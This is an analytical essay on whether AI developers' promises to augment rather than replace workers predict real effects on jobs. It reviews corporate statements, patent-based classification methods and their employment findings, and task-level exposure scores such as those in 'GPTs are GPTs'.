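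In proposals to governments, OpenAI has called for more flexible unemployment benefits, rapid cash assistance and training vouchers that would start automatically if certain indicators of disruption crossed a threshold, The Decoder reports. It also wants workers to help choose where employers use AI first. The proposals show that OpenAI takes the possibility of mass unemployment seriously enough to plan for it, though they don't prove that it privately expects it. A worker would not learn this from the post about augmenting and elevating people.

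In September Altman told software developers, many of whom build on OpenAI's models, that he disliked the comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution. He said he hoped for a new Renaissance in which people had more tools to create things (iProfesional's *Sam Altman rechazó comparar la IA con la Revolución Industrial* (2026)). A researcher comparing companies should compare their prospectuses with each other and their product pages with each other, because differences between a speech and a prospectus mostly reflect their audiences. Comparing Altman's speech with a rival's prospectus, for example, would not be a fair way to conclude that OpenAI cares more about workers.

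### Marketing or a guide to design

There are good reasons to suspect that developers' reassurances are marketing. Noahpinion links those of 2026 to polls in which Americans had turned strongly against AI, and to politicians' growing interest in controlling the industry. OpenAI may also have wanted to look friendlier than Anthropic, which had been gaining on it commercially. Shortly before Altman spoke at the Australian bank's conference, Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing to go public. In Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, he criticises the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses and says it should frame AI around freedom and empowerment. Some critics call such language "augmentation-washing". A later section examines that charge and Amazon's choice of words about its robots.

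On the other hand, OpenAI was already using this language in January, before Altman's remark about chief executives, when *AI for self empowerment* (2026) opened with the sentence "We create AI in order to empower people." A statement made for commercial reasons can also be true. Developers may have noticed that customers get more out of products that work with their staff, in which case an honest description of those products would also be profitable.

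Noahpinion also argues that talk of augmentation could come true because people repeat it. Researchers who think of AI as a tool for people might look for projects that give users new abilities, while those who think of it as a substitute for people would keep copying what people already do. Brynjolfsson's worry about the ambition to match human abilities rests on the same idea. But this is a conjecture about how researchers will behave, and the founders of Mechanize would reject it. If competition leads to full automation regardless of what any one developer wants, even a sincere augmentation goal will predict very little beyond the next few years.

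Amodei's warnings, like Altman's reassurances, are not plainly against his own interest. They make his company unpopular with the public, which might be a reason to trust them more than Altman's reassurances. But a product that can do the work of expensive employees is attractive to companies that want to cut costs, and Noahpinion suggests that talk of replacing people may appeal to corporate customers and investors.

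A developer's pricing may be better evidence of what its product is for than the tone of its statements. A developer that charges for each employee who uses its product loses money when a customer cuts staff, unless it can raise the price for those who remain. A developer that charges for each conversation its agent handles, as Salesforce did when it launched Agentforce, doesn't have this reason to care how many people its customer employs. Pricing doesn't determine what customers will do, but a promise to help workers is more believable from a developer that would lose revenue if its product replaced them.

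### Comparing words with products

Researchers can also study what developers say their products do, leaving aside what they say about workers. *Follow the money* (Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2026) builds an AI Startup Exposure index from short descriptions of AI startups funded by Y Combinator, an American investor that accepts around 1% of applicants or fewer. A language model, Meta's Llama 3, compared the product of each of almost 1,000 startups with O*NET's short descriptions of more than 1,000 occupations. An occupation's score, from 0 to 1, depends on how many startups the model matched to it. A different language model and a sample of European startups gave similar results.

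General office clerks scored highest, with data scientists and market research analysts also near the top. Judges, athletes and children's surgeons scored low. Database administrators scored about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05. An older index, based on the abilities each occupation requires, gives these two almost the same exposure because they rely on similar kinds of reasoning. Fenoaltea and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to ethics and the cost of mistakes, which make some work unattractive to startups even when AI could technically do it. The index is limited because it counts companies rather than sales. A legal product used by half of all law firms would count no more than one that nobody bought.

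The index does not measure whether a product helps people or replaces them. *Follow the money* (Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2024), the study's preprint, described a match as a product that could substitute for at least one of an occupation's essential tasks. The published version refers only to a match with the occupation's description. In both versions, the researchers take no position on whether AI will complement or substitute for workers. They suggest that occupations scoring high on both their index and the older one are the most likely to face substitution, but they call how to distinguish substitution from complementarity an open problem. They also conclude that adoption will be gradual, but the index cannot establish this, because a count of startups does not measure how quickly employers buy from them.

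Two of the products that the model matched to office clerks are labelled as helpers but can take over tasks that a clerk might be employed to do. Nowadays, a startup, makes an event-planning "copilot" that contacts venues, negotiates with them and handles the administration. Quickchat AI makes a platform for building "assistants" that can answer phone calls. These descriptions of what the products do also come from the developers, who may exaggerate, but they are easier to check than claims about helping workers. A customer can find out within weeks whether software negotiates with venues, while finding out whether it "elevated" anyone may take years.

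## How patent text is sorted into augmenting and automating inventions

A company that wants a patent has to describe its invention in detail, and examiners check the description before the government publishes it. Patents therefore provide evidence of what a technology does, independent of how its maker advertises it. Economists have used them to label millions of inventions as automation or augmentation. Most of these labels measure technical content, and only one method, which searches patents for sentences about saving labour, comes close to measuring a stated goal.

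### Turning words into numbers

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared the text of every ordinary US patent from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They call an invention automating if it substitutes for the labour in an occupation, and augmenting if it improves or extends what the occupation produces. The earlier estimate of how much American work is new since 1940 comes from the same study.

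Nobody could read millions of patents and compare each with hundreds of occupations, so the researchers used word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that places a word in a space where words with related meanings lie close together. "Research" and "quantify" share no root, but each is among the other's three closest neighbours. Vectors are useful here because an engineer and a civil servant may describe the same activity in different words.

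The program first deletes prepositions and other very common words and keeps the nouns and verbs. It then represents each document by a weighted average of its words' vectors:

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here each *x* is the vector of a word and each *w* is that word's weight. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in that document and rare in others. "Machine" gets a low weight because it appears in so many patents that it does little to distinguish one from another.

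To measure how close a patent *P* is to a job description *J*, the program calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(*P*, *J*) = (*P* · *J*) / (|*P*| × |*J*|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |*P*| is the length of the vector *P*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Because only direction matters, a forty-page patent can be very similar to a three-line job description.

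Suppose each word were represented by just two numbers, far fewer than in practice. Let "mail" be (5, 0), "machine" (1, 4), "sort" (1, 2), "nail" (0, 5) and "shape" (2, 1). A patent for a mail machine, with a weight of 3/4 on "mail" and 1/4 on "machine", becomes (4, 1). With equal weights on each word, the task "sort mail" becomes (3, 1) and the task "shape nails" becomes (1, 3). The patent's similarity to sorting mail is (4 × 3 + 1 × 1) / (√17 × √10), or about 0.997. Its similarity to shaping nails is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√17 × √10), or about 0.54.

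### Tasks for automation, job titles for augmentation

Autor and colleagues gave each occupation two texts. The first lists its tasks, taken from the 1939 and 1977 editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government handbook that preceded O*NET. The second lists job titles from an index that Census Bureau staff use to classify census responses. The researchers treat tasks as a job's inputs and titles as its outputs. A patent close to an occupation's tasks counts as automation, and a patent close to its titles counts as augmentation. The procedure is otherwise the same for both labels.

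A 1999 patent for a "method of strengthening and repairing fingernails" counts as augmentation for a group of beauty workers, because the group's job titles include "Technician, fingernail". A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor counts as automation for mail and paper handlers, because it resembles their tasks. Both results are plausible, although the nail patent could also have led to a kit that people use at home instead of going to a salon.

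In the third example, the program linked a 1979 patent for a "wash-and-wear coat" to the tasks of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, so the coat counts as automation. The coat doesn't wash anything, but it could still reduce demand for laundry work, so the label may be a reasonable guess about the outcome. However, the designer was presumably thinking of the people who would wear the coat, and may never have thought about laundry workers. The label shows that the patent and the task descriptions are about similar things, not what the inventor wanted.

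The sorting also doesn't reliably show whether a person still does the work. The program deletes prepositions, so "a machine sorts mail with a clerk" and "a machine sorts mail without a clerk" both become machine, sort, mail and clerk. Job titles are an imperfect stand-in for output, too. "Automatic welding machine operator", which Census staff added to the index in 1940, names the worker's equipment. A patent for a better automatic welder could be close to that title, and so count as augmentation, even if the new machine needed no operator.

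Autor and colleagues reduce the effect of odd matches by using many matches for each occupation. In each decade, they keep the 15% of patent-occupation pairs with the highest similarity and give more weight to patents that other patents cite often. Most occupations are linked to dozens of patents per decade, and some to thousands, so one odd match makes little difference. The labels are therefore better suited to comparing occupations than to judging a single product. Because the method keeps the top 15% of pairs for each label, it cannot show whether automation or augmentation is more common overall.

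A patent can be labelled as augmenting, automating, both or neither, and its labels can differ by occupation. One patent on storing confidential information counts as augmentation for computer scientists and as automation for billing clerks. The researchers expect computer scientists to use such inventions to automate the clerks' tasks. If a developer sold this software as a tool that empowers its users, the claim would be true of the computer scientists, but billing clerks could not learn from it how the software would affect their own work.

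Occupations with many automation links usually have many augmentation links too. The correlation between the two was 0.74 from 1980 to 2018, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. One reason is that many technologies both automate and augment. Another is that growing demand for an occupation's output attracts both kinds of invention. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may also partly reflect the difficulty of telling the two apart with their method. They learn about the difference by looking at occupations where one kind outweighs the other. Machinists and radiologic technologists had relatively more automation, for example, and industrial engineers had relatively more augmentation. The two labels do predict opposite changes in employment, which the next section covers.

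### Routine tasks, independent machines and stated aims

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, developed the word-vector method that Autor and colleagues built on, but they separate the two kinds of technology using only tasks. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, classified about 62% of the tasks as routine and the rest as non-routine. A patent that resembles an occupation's routine tasks counts as labour-saving, and one that resembles its non-routine tasks counts as labour-augmenting. The researchers analyse only "breakthrough" patents, the 10% that differ most from earlier patents while resembling later ones.

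Under this method, automated payment systems for car parks count as saving the labour of parking attendants, and a system for estimating construction costs counts as augmenting architects. A process for copying DNA counts as both augmenting biochemists and saving the labour of laboratory technicians. An automated loan-processing system resembles both the routine and the non-routine tasks of loan officers, so it isn't obvious whether it helps or replaces them overall.

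The two methods can classify the same patent in opposite ways. Autor and colleagues count closeness to any task as automation, so if the system for estimating construction costs passed their cut-off, they would class it as automating architects' work, while Kogan and colleagues class it as augmenting that work. A researcher who cites "augmenting patents" therefore has to specify which method classified them.

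Kogan and colleagues assume that machines can take over routine work but only assist with other work. They say that whether this assumption is appropriate is an empirical question. It was reasonable for their data, which end in 2016, but it suits newer technology less well. For example, if GPT-4 classified driving as non-routine, a patent for a driverless lorry would count as augmenting lorry drivers.

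Mann and Püttmann (2023), in *Benign Effects of Automation*, avoid this problem by classifying patents without considering workers. They define an automation patent as one that describes a device, either a machine or a program, that carries out a process independently, without human intervention except to start or supervise it. Cash machines, self-checkout tills and email management systems qualify, but so do a gaming machine and an information terminal for funeral homes, which may not take over anyone's tasks. They chose such a broad definition so that the label would not presuppose any effect on jobs.

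Researchers classified 560 patents by hand, and a second person reviewed every decision. They then trained an algorithm to reproduce these decisions, using 623 word stems such as "automat", "output" and "execut", and applied it to all 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2014. The share it classified as automation rose from 23% to 59% over that period. The algorithm matched the human coders' decisions on 77% of 199 patents outside the training set. On the training patents it matched 80%, only slightly better than the 75% or so that would result from labelling every patent "not automation", since about a quarter of them were automation patents. However, that approach would miss every automation patent, while the algorithm missed only about one in five.

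Mann and Püttmann have no label for augmentation. They put every patent that isn't for automation into a single remainder category, which includes most drug and chemical patents as well as patents for handheld tools. The fall in this category's share from 77% to 41% is therefore not evidence of a decline in technology that helps workers.

Unlike these three methods, *Robots and the origin of their labour saving impact* (Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues, 2020) uses what inventors say about labour. The researchers started with about 3.6 million US patent applications from 2009 to 2018 and found 29,789 that concerned robots, based on either their official classification or at least ten uses of words containing "robot". Then they searched these for sentences that combined a verb such as "reduce" or "replace", an object such as "cost" or "task", and a word such as "labor", "worker" or "manpower".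 The search found 1,666 patents. After reading the sentences, the researchers rejected nearly a quarter of those patents and kept 1,276, or 4.3% of the robot patents.

Montobbio and colleagues quote one patent that promises "decreased manpower requirements, and substantial cost savings". Another states that industries use automated systems to reduce labour costs. That statement gives a reason for automation in general, and an inventor could write it as background without thinking much about the jobs this invention might affect. Montobbio and colleagues checked whether such sentences came from just a few patent lawyers, and found more than 450 legal representatives, none of whom handled more than 37 of the patents.

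The 4.3% is a poor estimate of how many robots save labour, because inventors don't have to mention that their robots do so. The share also showed no clear trend, although robot patents roughly tripled over the decade. The researchers did not look for sentences that promise to help workers, so their method cannot identify stated augmentation goals. Squicciarini and Staccioli (2021), in *Labour-saving technologies and employment levels*, also searched for explicit labour-saving goals, using European robot patents from 1978 to 2019.

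Most owners of labour-saving patents are companies that use robots rather than make them. Boeing has the most of these patents, with 45, and Amazon and the delivery company UPS are among the top fifteen owners. A robot maker that promises to save labour leaves the decision about jobs to its customers, whereas Amazon can act on that aim in its own warehouses. A stated goal ought to be a better predictor when the company that states it also employs the workers.

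The table applies the four methods to three inventions. Autor and colleagues labelled the coat, and Kogan and colleagues labelled the cost-estimating system. The other entries are the labels the methods' rules would probably produce, and the robot is a hypothetical example.

| Method | Wash-and-wear coat | System for estimating construction costs | Warehouse robot whose patent promises lower labour costs |
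|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Automation for laundry workers | Automation for architects, if close enough to their tasks | Automation for warehouse workers |
| Kogan and colleagues | Labour-saving, if a breakthrough | Augmentation for architects | Labour-saving, if a breakthrough |
| Mann and Püttmann | Not automation | Automation, if it runs by itself | Automation |
| Montobbio and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered | Labour-saving |

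### Does automation dominate AI patents?

Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, report that automation dominates over augmentation in 24,758 AI patents. They attribute this partly to companies' interest in quick labour savings and to the limited influence that research in human-computer interaction, their own field, has on industry. If they are right, AI developers who promise augmentation are mostly patenting automation.

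They say they classified the patents by whether each patent emphasised automating tasks or involving people, and they cite two earlier papers for the analysis. Neither paper sorts the patents into those two groups.

The 24,758 patents come from Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*. For each of 17,879 tasks in O*NET, they found the AI patent with the most similar text. They compared texts using a newer kind of vector that represents a whole passage and reflects word order, because an average of word vectors cannot distinguish "data entry and analysis" from "analysis of entry data". They counted a task as affected by AI if its similarity to its closest patent was in the top 10% across all tasks. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are affected. Cardiovascular technologists scored highest, with 16 of their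 25 tasks affected.

Septiandri and colleagues define this score as a measure of automation; they did not establish that by examining what the patents do. If all 24,758 patents had described assistants that were useless without a human expert, a tenth of the tasks would still have passed the cut-off and been counted as automated.

The same kind of invention can count as automating or augmenting, depending on the definition. A patent for "Patient-Specific Therapy Planning Support" is the closest match to an orthodontist's task of developing treatment plans, so it adds to the orthodontists' automation score. Constantinides and Quercia later gave patient-specific therapy planning as an example of augmentation. Some matches are also wrong. People who operate computer-controlled machine tools sometimes have to change the machine's program, and the closest patent to that task was about recording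 network settings in a blockchain.

Septiandri and colleagues also measured augmentation separately, by comparing the patents with job titles, as Autor and colleagues had done. They concluded that some occupations, such as hearing aid specialists, would be "augmented rather than replaced", and gave this as a reason AI's effect on labour may be limited. Constantinides and Quercia drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same patents.

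The other paper, *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Kim, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), covers only 3,237 AI patents and addresses a different question. It classifies a patent as "disruptive" if later inventions cite it without citing the older work behind it, and as "consolidating" if they cite both. Tasks that resembled consolidating patents tended to be physical, predictable and done alone. Tasks that resembled disruptive patents were more often mental. They also seemed to be more often unpredictable and done alone, but these two differences were small enough to be due to chance.

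Constantinides and Quercia treat tasks people do alone as suited to replacement and tasks people do together as suited to augmentation. But software can also augment a task done alone, such as by marking suspicious areas on scans for a radiologist who still reads them. Kim and colleagues do not label any patent as automation or augmentation, and say they did not test whether the affected tasks led to job losses.

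Automation may well dominate AI patents, but these two papers can't establish it. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of the patents and decide for each one whether a person would still do the task. This is feasible, since Mann and Püttmann hand-coded 560 patents. Some cases would still be hard to decide. Constantinides and Quercia call the line between automation and augmentation blurry, since automating one task can free a worker's time for another.

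### Products without patents and patents without products

Many AI products never appear in patent data. Septiandri and colleagues note that companies can keep their designs secret, and that those that do get patents may only want to block a rival or defend themselves in court. A startup that builds an assistant on top of another company's model may have little to patent. The data are also old by AI standards. The latest patents in any of these studies are from 2022, and Septiandri and colleagues say their data do not capture large language models, the technology behind today's AI agents.

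Mann and Püttmann see the legal purpose of patents as an advantage, because applicants must describe their inventions exactly to get full protection. But an exact description of a mechanism may not show how employers will use it. Applicants usually want to protect as many uses as they can, so the same patent may cover a version that advises a clerk and a version that works without one. Applicants also write patents for examiners and courts, so they are less likely to reassure workers than they would be in a press release, but they have no particular reason to mention workers at all.

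A correctly labelled patent does not show that any employer has adopted the invention. Kogan and colleagues have no direct data on adoption, so they date each technology by the year of its patent, although the inventing firm may have used it earlier and other firms may adopt it much later. To estimate which industries use each invention, Mann and Püttmann relied on Canadian records in which patent officers noted the industries likely to use each new patent. They applied the pattern in Canadian patents from 1990 to 1993 to American patents from 1976 to 2014. An industry can therefore have a high automation score because officials thought that inventions of a certain type would be useful there, whether or not anyone bought them.

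## What the patent labels predict about jobs and pay

Some of the patent labels predict which occupations grow and which shrink, but they predict less reliably what happens to the people already working in those occupations.

### Job titles and employment since 1940

Autor and colleagues divided American employment into groups by occupation and industry, such as clerks in insurance, and measured how each group grew from 1940 to 1980 and from 1980 to 2018. Within the same industry, groups with more augmentation patents grew faster and groups with more automation patents grew more slowly. The researchers also counted the new job titles that appeared in each occupation. The table shows the estimated effect per decade of having 10% more patents of one kind and the same number of the other.

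| Outcome | 10% more augmentation patents | 10% more automation patents |
|---|---|---|
| New job titles, 1940–2018, direct comparison | +2.1% | No clear effect |
| Employment, 1940–2018, direct comparison | +0.14% | −0.10% |
| Employment, 1940–2018, using earlier breakthroughs | +0.36% | −0.42% |
| Employment, 1940–1980, using earlier breakthroughs | +0.52% | −0.28% (could be zero) |
| Employment, 1980–2018, using earlier breakthroughs | +0.28% | −0.51% |

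The effects on employment look tiny partly because they are for a 10% difference in patents, which is small when some occupations have dozens of linked patents and others have thousands. The estimates in the third row imply that twice as many augmentation patents would raise a group's employment by about 2.5% per decade relative to others in its industry, and twice as many automation patents would lower it by about 2.9%. Wage bills moved almost in step with employment. Because every comparison is within an industry, the estimates don't show whether automation reduced the total number of jobs in that industry or in the economy.

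Automation patents also seemed to predict new job titles when the researchers looked at them alone, but the association disappeared once they accounted for augmentation patents. The two kinds of patent tend to be linked to the same occupations (the correlation was already 0.63 between 1940 and 1980), so automation patents had seemed predictive only because they overlapped with augmentation patents. The overlap also means that many occupations are exposed to both kinds of technology, whose opposing effects may largely cancel out.

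New job titles can also appear without much help from technology. Population changes sped up their creation in occupations whose services came into greater demand, such as practical nursing and housekeeping, while competition from Chinese imports slowed it. In the 1940 census, people with newly created titles earned 6% more than similar people in the same broad occupation, but Autor and colleagues can't tell whether the new work paid better or attracted more skilled people.

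Growth in an occupation might also attract inventors and so cause the patents, rather than the other way round. To address this, the researchers identified breakthrough patents, the unusually original and influential ones, from two decades earlier. Occupations close to many breakthroughs usually had more patents of all sorts twenty years later, as other inventors built on the original ideas. The researchers then estimated how patenting affected employment using only the part of patenting that the earlier breakthroughs predicted. For example, breakthroughs in computing in the 1970s would lead to more software patents in the 1990s whether or not employers then wanted more clerks.

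Heavy patenting in a field did not predict breakthroughs there a decade later, so the breakthroughs probably did not just happen in fields that were already busy. But the method assumes that a breakthrough affects an occupation only through the patents that follow it. If news of the breakthrough also persuaded more students to train for the occupation, the estimate would include the effect of those extra students on jobs and pay.

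The estimates for 1980 to 2018 look worse for workers than the earlier ones. Autor and colleagues think automation may have intensified, but they warn that their measures are too rough for a definitive conclusion. A count of linked patents can be used to rank occupations, but twice as many patents doesn't necessarily mean twice as much new technology, and a typical patent from 1950 may not be equivalent to one from 2010. For the same reason, the figures of −0.42% and +0.36% are not good evidence that automation has the stronger effect.

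### Why augmentation can hurt the people already there

An occupation can grow while the people in it earn less. Kogan and colleagues could see this because they tracked individuals' earnings after a wave of related inventions, even when those people changed employer or occupation. The November 2025 revision of their study combines US Social Security earnings records for 1978 to 2016 with survey answers about people's occupations.

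The researchers sorted the patents into labour-saving and labour-augmenting before looking at employment, so the results are a fair test of the labels. For each kind of patent, the table compares workers with typical (median) exposure to those at the 90th percentile, who are more exposed than 90% of workers.

| Outcome | More labour-saving patents | More labour-augmenting patents |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, after ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
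| Earnings of people already in the job, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
| Earnings of newcomers, relative to what similar incumbents used to earn | No clear difference | +2.4% to +4.1% |

The results in the left column are what most people would expect. Employment fell by roughly 3% to 4% over the decade, and incumbent workers' earnings losses were about half the size of the 5.2-percentage-point fall in average five-year earnings growth during the Great Recession. For example, inventors patented many systems for processing retail orders automatically in the 1990s, and order clerks' hourly wages then fell by about 20% relative to those in other clerical occupations.

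Labour-augmenting patents (right column) raised the total wage bill, almost entirely because employers hired more people. Average pay hardly changed, yet incumbents earned less. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people in an occupation earn $50,000 each. After a new technology arrives, 20 of them leave, pay for the other 80 falls to $49,250, and employers hire 30 newcomers at $52,000. The occupation now has 110 people and a 10% higher wage bill, and average pay is still $50,000. Occupation-level data would show more jobs at the same average pay, even though everyone who stayed took a pay cut.

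Kogan and colleagues explain the losses by arguing that part of a worker's skill is specific to one generation of technology. Their example is software that estimates construction costs. An architect who has spent twenty years learning to judge costs may earn more than colleagues who can't. If software makes good estimates cheap, clients may commission more buildings and firms may hire more architects. But the firms will pay for skill with the software, which a recent graduate may have and the older architect may lack.

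If this is right, augmentation should most hurt the workers with the most old skill to lose, and it did. Labour-augmenting patents had almost no effect on the earnings of workers aged 25 to 35, while those aged 45 to 55 did worse by about 1.5 percentage points. Within the same occupation and industry, workers with below-average pay lost essentially nothing, while the best-paid 5% lost 4.6%. Labour-saving patents hurt workers about equally regardless of age or pay.

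Some of these workers lost much more than average. The researchers had no direct record of dismissals, so they counted anyone who changed employer and had earnings growth in the bottom fifth as having lost a job. About 17% of workers met this definition over five years. Greater exposure to labour-saving patents raised that share by 1.1 percentage points, enough to account for about half of the average earnings loss. Greater exposure to labour-augmenting patents raised it by 3.8 points among the best-paid 5%, but hardly at all among the lower-paid three quarters.

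I would put more weight on the pattern by age and pay than on the average loss from augmentation.

Kogan and colleagues repeated the analysis using breakthroughs in other fields of technology to predict exposure. The average loss was about the same size but no longer clearly different from zero, while older and better-paid workers still did significantly worse than others. The result for newcomers is less certain. The sample is small, and because people choose which occupations to enter, employers may have attracted more able people.

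Productivity grew faster in industries with more innovation of either kind. Workers there also earned about 2.5% more over five years for each standard deviation (a typical difference between industries) of extra innovation, after accounting for the effect on each worker's own tasks. An experienced architect could therefore lose from new architectural software but gain from other inventions that help the firm.

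A developer who promised that its software would augment architects might be right about the profession as a whole but still mislead many current architects, because people already in the profession may not share in its gains.

### Why places with more automation can gain jobs

Mann and Püttmann seem to contradict both studies. They compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, over 39 years. In zones whose industries had more new automation patents available, a larger share of the population had jobs five years later.

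The gains came entirely from services. Manufacturing workers did not benefit, and automation had negative effects in zones where many manufacturing jobs were repetitive. Wages rose in zones with few repetitive tasks and fell in the others. The benefits also weakened over time, which fits Autor and colleagues' less favourable estimates for the period after 1980.

Part of the disagreement comes from Mann and Püttmann's broad definition of automation, which covers devices such as printers that may not take over anyone's tasks. Some of these devices probably created work without replacing any. An automation label that covers them should predict job losses less well than one limited to patents that resemble workers' tasks.

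The level of analysis matters at least as much. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 jobs, 100 are for order clerks. Automatic ordering reduces the clerks to 80, but it also makes goods cheaper, so residents spend more at cafés and clinics, which hire 30 people. A researcher comparing occupations would find that employment fell by 20% among clerks and rose by about 3% in other occupations. A researcher comparing towns would find that total employment in this one rose by 1%. Both findings would be correct, and the clerks who lost their jobs might or might not be among the 30 people hired. Autor and colleagues say their findings are not directly comparable with Mann and Püttmann's, because one study is of occupations and the other is of places.

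If places with many automation patents also have many augmentation patents, some of the jobs that Mann and Püttmann attribute to automation may be due to augmentation. Similarly, automation patents seemed to predict new job titles until Autor and colleagues also measured augmentation patents.

### AI patents and circular labels

Most of this evidence predates modern AI. *Displacement or Augmentation?* (Chen and Wang, 2024) studied AI patents that American listed companies applied for between 2007 and 2023. Chen and Wang used a language model to identify which, if any, of seven abilities each invention involved: language, perception, engagement with users, inference, decision-making, learning and creativity. An invention could involve several. For example, a patent application from the insurer Allstate describes a system that assesses damage from photos and video, which the model classified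 as perception.

Chen and Wang then used online career profiles to see how each company's workforce changed in the occupations whose skills overlapped with its AI patents. Headcount rose after patents involving engagement, learning, creativity, language or decision-making, and fell after patents involving perception. Patents involving inference had no clear effect. After patents in engagement, learning and creativity, companies also added more people with skills unusual for their occupation, which suggests that the work had broadened.

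Companies that are about to grow may also apply for more patents, so Chen and Wang compared companies that happened to get lenient patent examiners with those that got strict ones. The US patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, so this comparison removes many other differences between the companies. But it measures the effect of obtaining a patent, which isn't quite the effect of the technology, because a company can often use its invention without a patent.

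The study also covers only the workforce of the company that owns the patent. If a software company hires more engineers after inventing an AI customer-service agent, the invention has added jobs there, even if every business that buys it closes its call centre.

Chen and Wang then labelled AI patents "augmenting" if they belonged to a category that had raised headcount, and "displacing" if they belonged to the one that had lowered it. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to study productivity, costs and company value. They found that augmenting patents raised productivity and displacing patents cut operating costs. But the study is not evidence that augmenting patents lead to more jobs, because Chen and Wang used the effect on headcount to assign the labels.

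The same problem affects a European study. Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, grouped about 190,000 patented inventions into 40 digital technologies and estimated their effects on employment in 320 regions from 2012 to 2019. They called a technology labour-saving if it reduced total employment and labour-augmenting if it increased it.

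Such labels can't be tested on the data that produced them. Suppose none of the 40 technologies affected jobs. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about two would still appear to have an effect by chance. If researchers labelled those two by the direction of the apparent effect, the labels would match the employment figures perfectly but have no predictive value. A proper test would assign the labels using data from some regions or years and check them against data from others.

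Such labels may also not carry over from one setting to another. Prytkova and colleagues classify machine learning as labour-saving in European regions, while Chen and Wang classify AI that learns as augmenting at American companies. The two categories aren't identical, and the studies measure employment in different places, so both results could be correct. But a worker who used the two labels to predict how a machine-learning product would affect their job would get opposite answers.

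The European study's other results are more useful because they don't depend on the labels. A region with one standard deviation more exposure to all the technologies together had a 1.8% higher employment rate by 2019. Employment rose by 4.7% for highly skilled workers and fell by 1.3% for middle-skilled workers. It seemed to rise for low-skilled workers too, but that estimate is less certain. Prytkova and colleagues argue that studies of single technologies, such as robots, often find job losses because they miss how technologies work together. Even the technologies they call labour-augmenting tended to reduce jobs for highly skilled people. Online learning platforms, for instance, can replace expert trainers.

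### Two centuries of patents

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, measure exposure to technology without using the two labels. They used a language model to describe the tasks of American occupations in each decade from 1850, and compared these descriptions with patents of the time. For each occupation, they calculated the average exposure of its tasks and how concentrated the exposure was in a few of them.

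Suppose two jobs each have ten tasks. New machines can do 30% of every task in the first job, while in the second they can do three tasks completely and the other seven not at all. Average exposure is 30% in both, but people in the second job can hand over the three tasks and spend their time on the other seven. People in the first job have no unexposed tasks to switch to. Liu and colleagues expected occupations like the second job to do better, and they did. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure lowered an occupation's employment growth by 11 to 13 percentage points over the next decade. A one-standard-deviation increase in how concentrated the exposure was in particular tasks raised growth by 6 to 7 points if average exposure stayed the same.

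Their two examples are the automatic telephone exchange, which took over nearly everything operators did, and a tool that handles academics' expense claims, which leaves them more time for research. A developer could describe either product as freeing people from tedious work. The difference is how much other work those people have, which one can learn from a list of their tasks.

The long record also shows that the link between a type of invention and employment can reverse. Inventions related to manual tasks were associated with falling employment for almost the whole period. Inventions related to mental tasks were associated with rising employment before about 1960 and falling employment afterwards, when computers began to take over such work. Forecasts based on the previous century of data would then have wrongly predicted that inventions for office work create office jobs. Interpersonal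 tasks showed no consistent link. Liu and colleagues also found that older workers suffered more from high average exposure, and Kogan and colleagues found much the same with different data.

They expect AI to bring another reversal, shifting demand towards occupations with less education, lower pay and more men, whereas technology in the 20th century favoured the opposite. They assume that AI will mainly replace mental tasks that take less than five years of training to learn. If AI also takes over the work of more experienced people, the forecast could be wrong even if the historical estimates are right.

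### From patents to promises

Two teams labelled patents in different ways, without using employment data, and both found that their labels predicted the direction of employment. This would be unlikely if "augmentation" and "automation" were only words, so the patent studies give good reason to think that technical content matters.

But the labels are the researchers' own, and neither team considered whether the inventor had promised to help workers. Stated goals would predict jobs as well as these labels do only if developers described their products roughly as the researchers would classify them. If developers' descriptions matched the labels 70% of the time, the labels matched what happened to jobs 70% of the time, and the errors were unrelated, the descriptions would match what happened to jobs 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

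Kogan and colleagues also point out that any single patent probably has little effect on earnings, so a support manager can't learn much about one vendor's product from their estimates.

Researchers could test stated goals more directly by collecting what developers said about their inventions before anyone used them. They could then compare inventions with the same technical label, setting those presented as helping workers against those presented as saving labour. If employment changed in the same way after both, the developers' statements would not improve on predictions made from the patent labels.

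## Scoring occupations task by task

Many AI products have no patent for researchers to label, so some researchers instead calculate exposure scores from the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation. These scores indicate how AI might affect an occupation, but they don't account for what developers say their products are for. Interpreters get the same score whether the makers of translation software promise to help them or replace them.

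### From task ratings to an occupation score

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for scoring exposure to large language models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A task scored E1 if ChatGPT alone would let an average worker finish it in half the time or less with no loss of quality, E2 if that would take extra software built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would be enough. The researchers rated the tasks along with people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4 rated them separately.

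Each occupation has three scores. The lowest, α, is the share of its tasks rated E1. The highest, ζ, is the share rated either E1 or E2. The researchers mostly use β, which counts each E2 task as half because the extra software would need further investment.

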